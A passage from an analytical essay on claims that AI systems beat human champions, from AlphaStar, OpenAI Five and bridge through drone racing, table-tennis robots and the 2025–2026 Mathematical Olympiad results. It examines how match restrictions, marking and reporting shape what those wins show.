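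AlphaStar played on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, under anonymous account names. Its opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know when they were facing a program. The final version played 30 games with each race and reached ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three were at the level of Grandmaster, the highest of Battle.net's seven leagues (unrelated to the chess title). DeepMind put AlphaStar above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe, so up to 180 players could have ranked above it. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* said below its headline that AlphaStar had beaten "all but the very best humans".

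TLO was one of the players with a higher rating, at 6,336. The paper gives a formula for converting a difference in these ratings into a probability:

chance of winning = Φ(rating difference / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. TLO would have a 54 per cent chance against AlphaStar's Protoss, 69 per cent against its Terran and 81 per cent against its Zerg. A rating based on 30 games has a margin of error of at least 250 points either way, so the gap of 61 points for Protoss could easily be chance. The 501 points for Zerg are probably a real difference. With its new limits, AlphaStar was therefore no better than level with a professional whom the earlier version had beaten 5–0 when he was playing his second-best race. Part of the change may be due to the new system having to learn three races on several maps.

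Anonymity also protected AlphaStar from opponents who might have studied it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether people could exploit the program by playing it repeatedly. They had to stop an earlier round of games after someone identified AlphaStar's account. Weaknesses are a serious possibility in StarCraft because strategies often beat one another in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. In their league, the researchers counted about 3 million such circles involving programs trained to find weaknesses in the others, but only about 200 among the main programs. MaNa said that he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

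mxdwn Games (2019) reported that AlphaStar would take on challengers at BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, where a speaker at the opening ceremony told the audience that they would not win. Casual games of this kind can show that a program is strong, but they have no agreed length or conditions. DeepMind's paper and its two announcements include no match against a reigning world champion.

### OpenAI Five and the 17 heroes

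In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Before the game starts, the teams take turns choosing heroes from a pool, which contained 117 at the time. This stage, called the draft, matters a great deal because heroes' abilities can work well or badly together.

OpenAI built OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 program in which five copies of one neural network each controlled a hero. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three exhibition match. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the first time an AI system had defeated the world champions of an esport.

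As with Ponanza's 2–0 win in shogi, the score alone is weak evidence of strength, and the program's longer record is better evidence. It lost to two professional teams at The International, a major championship, in August 2018, then won ten games in a row against other professional teams before beating OG twice. A side equal to its opponents would win all 12 games about once in 4,000 attempts, although the program was improving throughout and the earlier opponents were not world champions.

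These wins came in a reduced version of Dota 2. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, so both teams had to choose from those 17. OpenAI also removed several items that let a player control more than one unit. Fixed scripts, rather than the neural network, decided which items the program bought and in what order its heroes gained abilities. The program received at once all the information available to its team, while a person has to click around the map and through menus to find it. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, compared with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250. Berner and colleagues do not believe the differences in what each side could see had much effect on the comparison.

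The smaller pool of heroes probably mattered more, because it made the draft far easier for a computer. With 17 heroes, there are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five. OpenAI had the program estimate its chance of winning with each of them beforehand, then used these estimates to find the best choice at each turn of the draft. With 117 heroes, there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ combinations, more than four billion times as many, so the same method would have been impractical. In the first game against OG, the program's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 52.8 per cent to 65.1 per cent after OG's first choice, before play had begun.

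An exhibition in August 2018 also suggests that the draft mattered. OpenAI Five won two games against a team of commentators but lost the third, in which the audience chose its heroes.

OpenAI argues that a larger pool of heroes would mainly have meant more training. Training with 80 heroes was about 20 per cent slower than with 17, and Berner and colleagues suggest that a program could reach a similar level with roughly 20 per cent more time. This is plausible but unproven, because they measured only the early part of training and tested each program with the same five heroes, so they did not learn how well it played the others. The estimate also leaves out the problem of drafting from a larger pool.

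### A public trial of 7,257 games

Berner and colleagues accepted that one match against the champions did not show whether the program could cope with unusual tactics. To test this, OpenAI let the public play against it online from 18 to 21 April 2019. The program played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 per cent of them. It lost 42 games, to 29 different teams.

The 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, sometimes straight after the draft. Leaving these out lowers the win rate only to 99.0 per cent. A more common mistake is to treat 99.4 per cent, the share of games won, as the share of opponents beaten. Vinyals and colleagues say that OpenAI Five defeated 99.4 per cent of online players, and Berner and colleagues say something similar in one passage. In fact, 99.1 per cent of teams never beat OpenAI Five. The two figures are close here, but they would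 have been far apart if each team had played hundreds of games and won one.

The 29 teams won 42 games between them. Since teams played only 2.3 games on average, this suggests that some of the 29 were much stronger than the rest or had found a tactic they could repeat. The paper does not name them. The trial was open to anyone, which made it a harder test of worst-case reliability than any AlphaGo or Deep Blue faced, although four days gave people little time to find a weakness.

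OpenAI turned the program off on 22 April, the day after the trial ended. Over two months from May 2019 it trained a second one, Rerun, which won over 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five's two wins against OG make it very likely that it could beat them in more than 2 per cent of games. If so, by the argument that Grace used for AlphaGo, Rerun should have beaten OG more than half the time. However, the paper reports no games between Rerun and people, and Rerun trained on the same reduced version of Dota 2.

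### NooK and bridge without the bidding

Bridge is a card game for two pairs of partners, each player holding 13 cards. It begins with bidding, in which players make competing bids on how many rounds, or tricks, their side will win. Bids also tell a partner about the bidder's hidden cards, in a limited code. One player from the side that wins the bidding becomes the declarer, and the other pair defends. The declarer plays both their own cards and their partner's, which lie face up and are called the dummy.

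In March 2022 the French company NukkAI held a two-day event in Paris with its program NooK and eight bridge champions. The eight had won a total of 16 world titles, according to Hwang (2022) in *AI-Powered Robot Beats World Bridge Champions*. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Beats Eight World Champions at Bridge* says the champions played 800 deals in 80 sets of ten. There was no bidding, and each champion played both their own cards and the dummy's against two of the best existing bridge programs. NooK also played against computer opponents, and it came out ahead when the organizers compared its scores with the champions'.

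NooK therefore never played the champions, so Hwang was wrong to write that it "played against" them. Brogan wrote more carefully in the first sentence of *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* that NooK had beaten their "records", but the headline left out this distinction.

Noam Brown, who helped create Libratus and Pluribus, objected on Twitter that AI had not beaten human champions at bridge. *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games* (Vanian, 2022) reports that Brown called bidding the hardest part of bridge and said playing with people who adapt is much harder than playing with a fixed program. He concluded that bridge remained unsolved.

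Brown was right about the headline claim. The format tested only the declarer's role, which a player has in about a quarter of deals in ordinary bridge. It left out bidding and defending, and the champions had no partner to cooperate with. But comparing scores under similar conditions removes much of the luck of the cards, as duplicate deals do in poker, so NooK's result is reasonable evidence that it was better than the champions at playing a declarer's cards against those programs. The result would be less impressive if its developers had been able to practise against the same programs beforehand.

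A 2025 speaker biography from the Milken Institute still uses the stronger wording. It credits NukkAI's program with having "outperformed eight world bridge champions" and does not mention that the match left out bidding.

### Which restrictions helped the machine

One way to judge a restriction is to ask which side would have gained if the organizers had lifted it on the morning of the match.

| Restriction | Who would have gained from lifting it |
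|---|---|
| Limits on AlphaStar's actions and view, late 2019 | The machine |
| Protoss only, on one map, December 2018 | The humans, because AlphaStar had trained for nothing else |
| Anonymous accounts for AlphaStar | The humans, who could have prepared for it |
| 17 heroes in Dota 2 | The humans, because OpenAI Five could not play the other 100 |
| Scripted purchases for OpenAI Five | The humans on the day, though OpenAI thought a program that learned to buy items might do better eventually |
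| No bidding in bridge | Almost certainly the humans, because NooK had only to play the cards |
| Computer opponents in bridge | Unclear |

Of the changes made for these matches, only the limits on AlphaStar's speed and sight made the contest fairer to people. Most of the others let the machine avoid something it had not learned. DeepMind described both the January and the October results as free of "game restrictions", and nobody had in fact simplified StarCraft's rules. But the January matches also lacked the restrictions that would have limited AlphaStar.

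A result achieved under a restriction that helps the machine still has value if the claim includes the restriction. OG tried to win two complete games and lost both, so OpenAI Five did beat the world champions at a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 heroes. The claim about NooK needs a bigger correction because the format changed what the score measured. The score compared two sets of results in one part of bridge, and no champion was trying to stop NooK from winning.

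Altering the game also makes the champion's title less informative. OG won their title in a game with 117 heroes, and nobody held a title in the version with 17. They played without most of the heroes they knew, against a program that had trained for months on the smaller pool. Another team might have been better at the reduced game, particularly with time to practise it. TLO's 5–0 loss counts for less than MaNa's for the same reason.

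### Why the developers stopped there

None of the three programs has a published win over a reigning champion under unrestricted rules. AlphaStar played the full game of StarCraft II, but not against a reigning champion. OpenAI Five played the reigning Dota 2 champions under restricted rules. NooK played a restricted form of bridge, and its opponents were not reigning champions.

The developers probably had little reason to go further. Berner and colleagues call games "stepping stones" towards solving real-world problems, and DeepMind wrote that StarCraft was "just a game" but that the methods used to play it might be useful elsewhere. Adding the other 100 heroes would have required OpenAI to use more computing to repeat a result it had already announced as a win over the world champions. IBM was in a similar position after 1997.

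Rematches are also harder to arrange in video games, because publishers change their games every few months, while the rules of chess are the same as when Deep Blue played. OpenAI modified its program about once every two weeks to keep up with new versions of Dota 2 and its own design changes, and switched to the latest version eight days before the match with OG. Blizzard changed the set of official StarCraft maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's final test, so DeepMind used only the four maps that remained from the old set. Once a program is switched off, the version of the game it was trained on soon goes out of use, and its makers would have to train it again for a rematch.

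Bridge does not have this problem. Brown said in 2022 that he was not working on bridge, and that whichever team actually beat the world champions would deserve the credit.

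## Robots against human champions in drone racing and table tennis

In a physical sport, the machine's body and sensors are part of the playing conditions. Deep Blue could stay at a research centre outside New York while an operator moved its pieces, but a robot athlete has to see the course or the ball and move in time. The organisers therefore have to decide which cameras and motors the robot may use and how fast it may react.

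### Swift in a hangar near Zurich

In drone racing, pilots fly small four-rotor aircraft through a course of square gates. Each pilot wears a headset showing live video from the drone's camera. In June 2022 a University of Zurich group led by Davide Scaramuzza raced its autonomous drone, Swift, against three leading pilots on a purpose-built track in an airport hangar, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. The group kept the races quiet until *Nature* published its paper at the end of August 2023, so Swift's win can be dated to either June 2022 or August 2023.

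Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe the races in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates, and the pilots had a week to practise.

| Pilot | Title | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | Drone Racing League world champion, 2019 | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | Twice winner of the MultiGP International Open World Cup | 7 | 4 |
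| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Vanover had won his title three years earlier, and several drone racing leagues each name a champion, so "the world champion" is even less clearly defined in this sport than it was in chess in 1997.

Swift's 15 wins in 25 races are weak evidence that it was the better racer, because a racer only as good as its opponents would win at least that many about 21 per cent of the time. The evidence that it was faster is stronger. Swift recorded the fastest race of the event, half a second ahead of the best human time, and only two of its ten losses came from being slower. It hit a gate in four of the others and collided with the other drone in four. Some of Swift's wins may have come from human crashes too, but the pilots could fly on after a crash if the drone still worked, while Swift had not been trained to recover. Swift also took no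 account of its opponent, so it always flew for the fastest expected time, even with a clear lead, when a human pilot can slow down to avoid a crash.

The drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion. Swift used only onboard sensors during the races, but the researchers had prepared it with a motion-capture system, a set of fixed cameras that measures a drone's position very accurately. They recorded flights on the race track and used the recordings to make their simulator more realistic before a final round of training. The pilots' week of practice was a fair counterpart to this, but a team could not prepare this way with motion capture at a league race, where somebody else controls the building. Kaufmann and colleagues accept that Swift could fail if the track looked different than it did in training, for instance under different lighting.

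*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes time trials in Zurich that same month, in which another program was faster than the same three pilots. That program received its position from motion capture while it flew, which Kaufmann and colleagues consider unfair because human pilots have only the view from the drone. If the time trials count, they are a second win over the same champions, but by a machine with much better information.

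### Two competitions in Abu Dhabi

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) and the Drone Champions League (DCL) held the next contest on 11 and 12 April 2025. The organizers, rather than the researchers, designed the track and the hardware. They allowed one forward-facing camera and a sensor for acceleration and rotation, with no motion capture and no precise measurement of the track. TU Delft's team won. The university dates the event to "Saturday, April 14", but that day was a Monday.

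The best autonomous drones then raced the best human pilots in a knockout tournament. Each match was a single race of two laps through 11 gates. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the Delft system and reproduces the organizers' times.

| Round | Delft's time | Opponent | Opponent's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 s | Vicent | none |
| Semi-final | 16.59 s | Killian | none |
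| Final | none | Yuki | none |

None of the three pilots recorded a time against the Delft drone, and in the final the drone did not record one either. Under the Zurich rules, if neither drone recorded a time, the one that had flown farther won. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that the system posted faster times than the three champions, which is true only if the comparison includes the champions' other races. Killian's best time in the tournament was 19.71 seconds and Yuki's was 20.74.

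The three-second gap is better evidence than the three wins. The Delft drone was much faster than the people it raced but not especially reliable. The version that flew the quarter-final completed five of its seven flights overall. At that rate, a drone would finish three races in a row only about 36 per cent of the time. Bahnam and colleagues also had slower, more reliable versions, one of which completed 88 per cent of 43 flights.

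In their abstract, Bahnam and colleagues call the beaten pilots "three human world champion pilots", but TU Delft's announcement calls them former DCL champions. A bet that an autonomous drone would beat a reigning champion would therefore not have paid out, but a bet that one would beat human champions in an independently run competition would have.

The organizers repeated the event in January 2026, and this time the human, MinChan Kim of South Korea, beat a drone from TII Racing in a best-of-nine final. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organizers, gives his title as World FPV Champion (FPV, or first-person view, is the kind of racing described above). The score was 4–4 before the last race, according to an Arabic report in Khaleej Times (2026), and then the autonomous drone hit a gate and could not continue. Kim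 had often let it take an early lead while he flew a cleaner line and waited for it to crash. Aisha Alshehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that Kim could recover from a crash and her drone could not, the same difference that had shown up in Zurich.

Delft's win still stands because Kim raced against a different drone, TII's. That drone was faster than Delft's that week, with a best lap of 12.03 seconds against 12.83, and Kim beat it 5–4, the closest score possible in nine races. His win does count against any claim that autonomous drones now beat every human pilot. Judging by these three events, machines have the higher top speed and people are better at finishing races. Autonomous drones first beat human champions in 2022 if a laboratory track counts, and in 2025 otherwise.

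### Ace and the table-tennis professionals

Robots arrived later in table tennis. Google DeepMind's robot played at amateur level in 2024. Earlier studies tended to change the rules to suit the robot, as SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* notes.

Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, played its first official-style matches in April 2025, with two umpires from the Japanese Table Tennis Association. It won three of five matches against elite players, who have more than ten years of experience and train about 20 hours a week, and lost both matches against the professionals Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone. It won 7 of 13 games against the elite players and 1 of 7 against the professionals.

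These results were a year old and out of date when *Nature* published them on 22 April 2026. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (June 2026) lists nine sessions against eight professionals between February and April. Each session had two to four matches, each the best of three games.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Outside umpires | Ace's matches, won–lost | Ace's games, won–lost |
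|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 195 (women) | No | 3–0 | 6–0 |
| Shiomi, February | 32 (women) | No | 3–1 | 7–3 |
| Ono | 296 (men) | No | 0–3 | 0–6 |
| Shiomi, March | 32 (women) | No | 2–0 | 4–0 |
| Okano | 179 (men) | No | 2–0 | 4–0 |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | Yes | 3–0 | 6–1 |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | Yes | 1–2 | 3–4 |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | Yes | 1–1 | 3–2 |
| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | Yes | 2–0 | 4–0 |

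Sony says above its table that licensed umpires officiated all the matches, but a note below the table marks five of the sessions as internal assessments without outside umpires. This matters less than it might because Ace won a similar share of its matches either way, 10 of 14 without outside umpires and 7 of 10 with them.

A claim that a match followed "official competition rules" should name the body that set them, just as a claim of "standard tournament conditions" in chess should give the year. Under the rules of the International Table Tennis Federation (ITTF), a player has to lead by two points to win a game that reaches 10–10, but four of Ace's games in 2026 finished 11–10. Those scores presumably come from a Japanese league rule, since Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026) says the 2025 matches were played under the rules of Japan's professional league, although Sony AI's *Inside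 Project Ace* (2026) cites the ITTF's.

The matches were also shorter in 2026. The professionals played best-of-three matches that year, but Ace's two matches against Ando and Sone in 2025 totaled seven games, so they must have used a longer format. Ace won 37 of its 53 games in 2026, so its success probably didn't depend on the shorter format.

Ace won 13 of its 14 matches against women and 4 of 10 against men. Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist in the team event, guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, because a man with a better serve or more power could break through its defence. The results fit her estimate, but most of the men had never ranked anywhere near 50th, and Ono, whose best ranking was 296th, won all six games against Ace. A single opponent's style may matter a great deal. Most of the professionals were also playing Ace for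 the first time, while Sony had trained it on shots recorded in its earlier matches, including internal ones against professionals.

No reigning world champion has played in any of these matches. Kihara, ranked 26th in April 2026, was the highest-ranked player at the time of play, and Hirano had ranked fifth in 2017. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, said on the company's website in April that "some people are still better than this system".

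Stone also called Ace the first expert-level competitor in any real-world sport, which overlooks Swift. In June, Sony AI made the narrower and more defensible claim that Ace was the first robot to beat professionals in an adversarial sport under official rules. Drone racers can get in each other's way, but Swift flew as if it had no opponents. Both groups place their robots in a line that begins with Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. The University of Zurich's *On the cover page of Nature* (2023) dates that win to 1996, which is correct only for a single game, and Sony AI incorrectly dates it to 1998.

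### Whether a faster body makes the win uninteresting

A motorcycle can outrun any sprinter, but people don't count that as a victory for artificial intelligence. Billingsley, a retired professor of mechatronics, raised a milder version of this objection to Ace, Sony's table tennis robot. He told the Associated Press, in a story Fortune carried as *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026), that he did not want to belittle the achievement but that Sony had "used sledgehammer techniques".

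In drone racing, people and programs flew the same kind of aircraft, so the objection does not apply to the body, but their senses and reaction times still differed. Swift responded to what it sensed in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, and it could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. But its camera took only 30 pictures a second, compared with 120 for the pilots' cameras. Swift left the podium 120 milliseconds earlier on average, which could account for about a quarter of its half-second lead over the best human time.

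Swift also gained time through its choice of path. In the split-S, where a drone passes through an upper gate and dives back through the one below it, the pilots were faster at the beginning and the end but slower overall, because Swift turned more tightly. Kaufmann and colleagues hypothesize that Swift optimizes over a longer stretch of track, while people plan about one gate ahead. If they are right, a pilot with quicker reflexes would still have lost time there.

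The objection has more force in table tennis. Ace has twelve cameras and reacts in 20 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for an elite player. A ball travelling at 10 metres a second covers about 2.1 metres in those extra 210 milliseconds, most of the length of the table. Between 2025 and 2026, Sony also fitted stronger motors and removed more than 4 kilograms from the robot's base.

By Stone's account, Ace hit with less force and spin than its five elite opponents in 2025, but it still beat three of them. In 2026 its shots were about as fast as the professionals' and had less spin than their best. Hirano found it hard to play because it made no mistakes in steady rallies, was already in position when the ball came, and gave no sign of where it would hit next. Seeing the ball early would explain the first two, so I think Ace's advantage comes mainly from sensing and reaction time and hardly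 at all from strength.

Sony AI replies that the milestone concerns the whole system. Fast cameras are useful only if the program can estimate spin from them, and a good estimate is useful only if the arm moves as predicted. Better equipment was evidently part of the reason this robot reached a level that hundreds of table-tennis robots built since 1983 had not. According to Peter Dürr, who leads the project, the earlier teams often used standard robot arms and did not optimize the hardware deeply, so their results give Sony AI's reply only limited support.

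The reply still holds if the claim is that a machine can win at table tennis, since the sport mostly tests seeing and moving. It does not support the claim that Ace makes better decisions than professionals. Stone himself says that most of what Ace has learned is skill, meaning how to move its joints and strike the ball, and he sees room for improvement in tactics and strategy. Sony could test the claim about decisions by delaying Ace's camera data enough that the robot reacts no faster than a person, much as DeepMind limited AlphaStar's actions. If the delayed robot still beat professionals, the sledgehammer objection would fail.

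### RoboCup's goal for 2050

RoboCup, an international competition for football-playing robots, set its goal decades in advance. It aims for a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the World Cup holders by 2050 under the official rules of FIFA, football's world governing body.

This wording settles several points that people later argued about in other games. FIFA decides who holds the title, so a private match against a former champion would not count. The organizers could not shrink the pitch or leave out part of the game to suit the robots, as OpenAI did with Dota 2 and NukkAI did with bridge. The word "humanoid" also rules out a team on wheels, which answers part of the objection about bodies. But the wording sets no limit on speed, strength or reaction time, so eleven humanoids that ran twice as fast as people would satisfy it.

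Other terms are still undecided. FIFA runs separate World Cups for men and women, and Ace's results show how much the choice between the two champions could matter. If the men's tournament keeps its four-year cycle, it will be held in 2050, so the required opponent could change halfway through the final year. The robots need to win only one game, which a weaker team can do with a lucky goal. FIFA's rules were written for people, so a referee would have to decide whether a metal leg is safe equipment.

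The World Cup holders would also have to agree to play. Drone pilots and table-tennis professionals risked little by competing against Swift and Ace, but a World Cup team would risk injury to some of the most expensive players in the world.

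## Olympiads and programming contests, where a grader replaces the opponent

In a written contest, everyone works on the same problems, and graders' scores decide the ranking without any head-to-head play. Once the problems are public, a company can give them to its program and say where the program would have ranked, much as NukkAI compared NooK's bridge scores with those of eight champions. Disputes about these results therefore mostly concern who marked the answers and how the program produced them.

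### What a gold medal requires

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for students under 20, with up to six from each country. They sit two exams on successive days and have four and a half hours in each to solve three problems, writing full proofs with pen and paper. A complete solution to each problem earns 7 points, so a perfect score is 42.

About half the contestants receive medals, and the organizers aim for one gold for every two silvers and three bronzes, so roughly the top twelfth get gold. The organizers choose the cut-off after marking, and ties can make the share of golds larger. In 2025 the cut-off was 35 points, equal to five complete solutions, and Tomorrow's World Today reports that 67 of the 630 contestants solved five problems.

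A gold medal is much easier to win than first place. According to NDTV, five people had perfect scores in 2025, so a program with 35 points beat most of the contestants but not those five.

The winners aren't the world's best mathematicians either. Kevin Buzzard, a professor at Imperial College London, recalled that when he arrived at university with his own IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the researchers there. Another mathematician, Daniel Litt, pointed out that contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. But he rejected the idea that any mathematics graduate could do as well, because most strong students could not solve five of the six problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) collects these and many other reactions.

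Medal cut-offs depend on how the students do, so the same score can earn different medals in different years. Google DeepMind's system scored 28 points in 2024 and reached the silver standard, but in some years 28 points are enough for gold.

### Two scores of 35

The 2024 system solved four problems, but it took two to three days, according to Antena 3's *AI a rezolvat perfect problemele de la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică*, a Romanian report based on an AFP news agency story. People first had to translate the problems for it. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, had scored 35 points within the contest's time limits. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, found this much more impressive than the 2024 result.

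| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to the contest | Tested its model independently | Worked with the organizers |
| Time | Two sessions of four and a half hours | The same limits |
| Form of the problems | The official wording | The official wording |
| Special preparation | None for the IMO, by its own account | A collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and general hints |
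| Who marked the proofs | Three former IMO medallists | IMO coordinators |
| Announcement | 19 July | 21 July |

Neither system was an official contestant, and neither could have won a medal. "Gold-medal level" means only that the score reached the students' cut-off.

Both systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this was an unlucky set for measuring progress. The first five problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Greg Burnham, whose comments Mowshowitz quotes, noted that more than 15 per cent of the students solved the third problem, which is usually one of the two hardest. That was a higher share than for any third problem in the previous ten years. A gold-level score in 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of a sudden improvement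 than the change from silver to gold suggests.

The two-day difference in the announcements caused a separate dispute. OpenAI published its result after the closing ceremony but before the closing party. Harmonic, another company that had worked with the organizers, said that the IMO's board had asked it and other companies to wait until 28 July. Noam Brown, who had moved to OpenAI since his work on poker, said that a board member had asked OpenAI to wait only until after the award ceremony, and that it had. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI had not been part of the arrangements with the other companies. Brown said OpenAI had earlier declined the organizers' offer of a version of the contest in Lean, a formal language for computer-checkable proofs. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had broken no agreement but had failed to honor the competition properly.

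The dispute was mainly about courtesy to the students, but it also affects the date of the milestone. The date is 19 July if a forecaster accepts a company's own marking, and 21 July if they require marking by the contest's coordinators.

### Whether the marking was official

Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed in Google DeepMind's announcement that its system had earned 35 points. Demis Hassabis called this the first official gold-level grading of an AI system. Some of the students' graders objected to that kind of language.

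The forum post *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes the normal marking process. Coordinators use confidential marking schemes, hear from the leaders of the national teams, and discuss difficult cases with other coordinators and the person in charge of each problem to keep the marks consistent. The coordinator writes that at the closing party, company representatives instead walked around with laptops and asked coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot, and that no formal agreement or rules governed AI participation. Another person who had helped set and mark the problems wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best", because consulting one or two coordinators is very different from submitting work through the full process.

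Neither critic names a company, so it is unclear how far their criticism applies to Google DeepMind. Dolinar's confirmation is good evidence that the IMO accepted the company's score, but not that the marking followed every step used for the students.

Independent marking mattered more than usual in 2025 because both systems scored 35, and losing a single point on any of the five proofs would have reduced either result to silver. OpenAI's proofs were also strangely written. In *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025), a discussion among researchers who work on computer proofs, one participant reported that some readers would have taken points off a student for writing that way. OpenAI chose its own three markers, who had to agree on each score but did not have the IMO's marking schemes.

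The scores are nonetheless probably right. Both companies published their proofs, so anyone who knows enough mathematics could look for mistakes. A reader with some competition experience checked the solutions to problems 1, 4 and 5 and commented under the coordinator's post that they expected full marks for each.

Graders can mark a published proof again years later, but the proof does not show how the program found it. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Dolinar said the IMO could not validate the methods, including how much computing the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced.

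### What the time limit leaves out

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, explained why these missing details matter by imagining a national team whose leader changes the exam's format. The leader might give the students several days for each problem, rewrite the questions in an easier form, let them use computers and textbooks, or steer them towards promising approaches. The six students might also work together, or each hand in a solution so that the leader can submit the best. If no solution is good enough, the leader might withdraw the team without telling anyone it took part. The students would still have written every proof, but a team that could not reliably win bronze under normal conditions might reliably win gold.

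Some of these changes did not apply in 2025. OpenAI says its model had the official wording and used neither tools nor the internet, and Mowshowitz considered the lack of tools confirmed for both OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems. But Google DeepMind's system explored several solutions at once and combined them, which resembles the cooperation between students that Tao described.

The advantage of choosing the best of several attempts is easy to calculate. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

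chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of six students has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A program of the same ability that makes 32 attempts has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. These figures are upper limits, because real attempts are likely to fail for the same reasons, and someone or something must also recognize the correct proof. If the program submitted one of its 32 attempts at random, its chance would still be 10 per cent. Alexander Wei of OpenAI said that its model "knew" it had no correct solution to problem 6, which suggests that the model had at least some ability to judge its own work.

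A time limit also constrains a machine less, because the company can add computers. Tao compared this to putting the students in an expensive machine in which months or years pass during the four and a half hours. Neither company published its computing costs. Mowshowitz was 80 per cent confident that OpenAI's run had cost more than $1 million, but he was guessing, based only on his reasoning that the company would have been willing to pay that much and could have achieved the result at that price before it could do so for less.

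Mowshowitz doubted that the missing details changed the main conclusion. He considered parallel attempts fair because a company that can run many copies of a program on a contest problem can do the same with other work. He also argued that nearly all high-school students would still score zero even with most of the advantages on Tao's list.

Mowshowitz and Tao were answering different questions. Mowshowitz is right that the proofs show these systems could solve five hard problems in an afternoon or two, however much computing they used. Tao objects to ranking the systems against the students or each other, and for that purpose the number of attempts and the amount of computing matter a great deal. Chess has a milder version of the problem, since nobody limited how many processors IBM could use for Deep Blue. But Deep Blue had to make each move in front of its opponent, whereas a company that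 tests its own model in private can withhold a bad result. Students can't withhold theirs, because the IMO publishes all their scores, including zeros.

### The perfect scores of 2026

The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai from 10 to 20 July with 666 contestants from 117 teams, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Seven contestants scored 42. In the week the contest ended, two Chinese companies announced that their systems had also scored 42. Huawei's system is called Celia, and the model from Xiaohongshu, which runs the social network RedNote, is called dots-note-3.0.

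The companies said that their systems received the problems only after the students had finished and had to return answers by a deadline. Xiaohongshu added that human intervention was forbidden and that the organizers had marked the solutions. If this is accurate, the conditions were better than in 2025, when OpenAI arranged its own test and coordinators complained about being asked for verdicts at a party. The companies' descriptions do not include how much computing the systems used or how many attempts they made.

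*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits Xiaohongshu with the first perfect score. The company was more careful, saying that no large language model had previously achieved a perfect score "under the IMO's official judging process" (quoted in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*).

The qualification matters because other systems may have done equally well outside that process. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported on LinkedIn that all four scored 42. His own test is weak evidence, particularly once the problems are public. Still, if he marked the proofs even roughly correctly, several companies' models could achieve a perfect score that summer, and being first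 depended mostly on having official markers.

Infostart's headline, *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026), means "AI won the Mathematical Olympiad". The Standard's headline is more accurate, because seven students also had full marks and the systems could only equal them. The 2026 results make it very likely that the best systems could match the best students on IMO problems. Because the test has a maximum score, the results do not show whether the systems were better than those students, or by how much.

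### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, argued in November 2021 about how suddenly AI would improve, and looked for a prediction on which they disagreed. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning IMO gold by 2025 at 8 per cent in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16 per cent.

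They bet no money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would receive one "bit" of credit as a forecaster, and otherwise Christiano would receive an eighth of a bit. These amounts follow from how much probability each man gave to the outcome:

- if an AI wins gold, log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky;
- if no AI wins gold, log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano.

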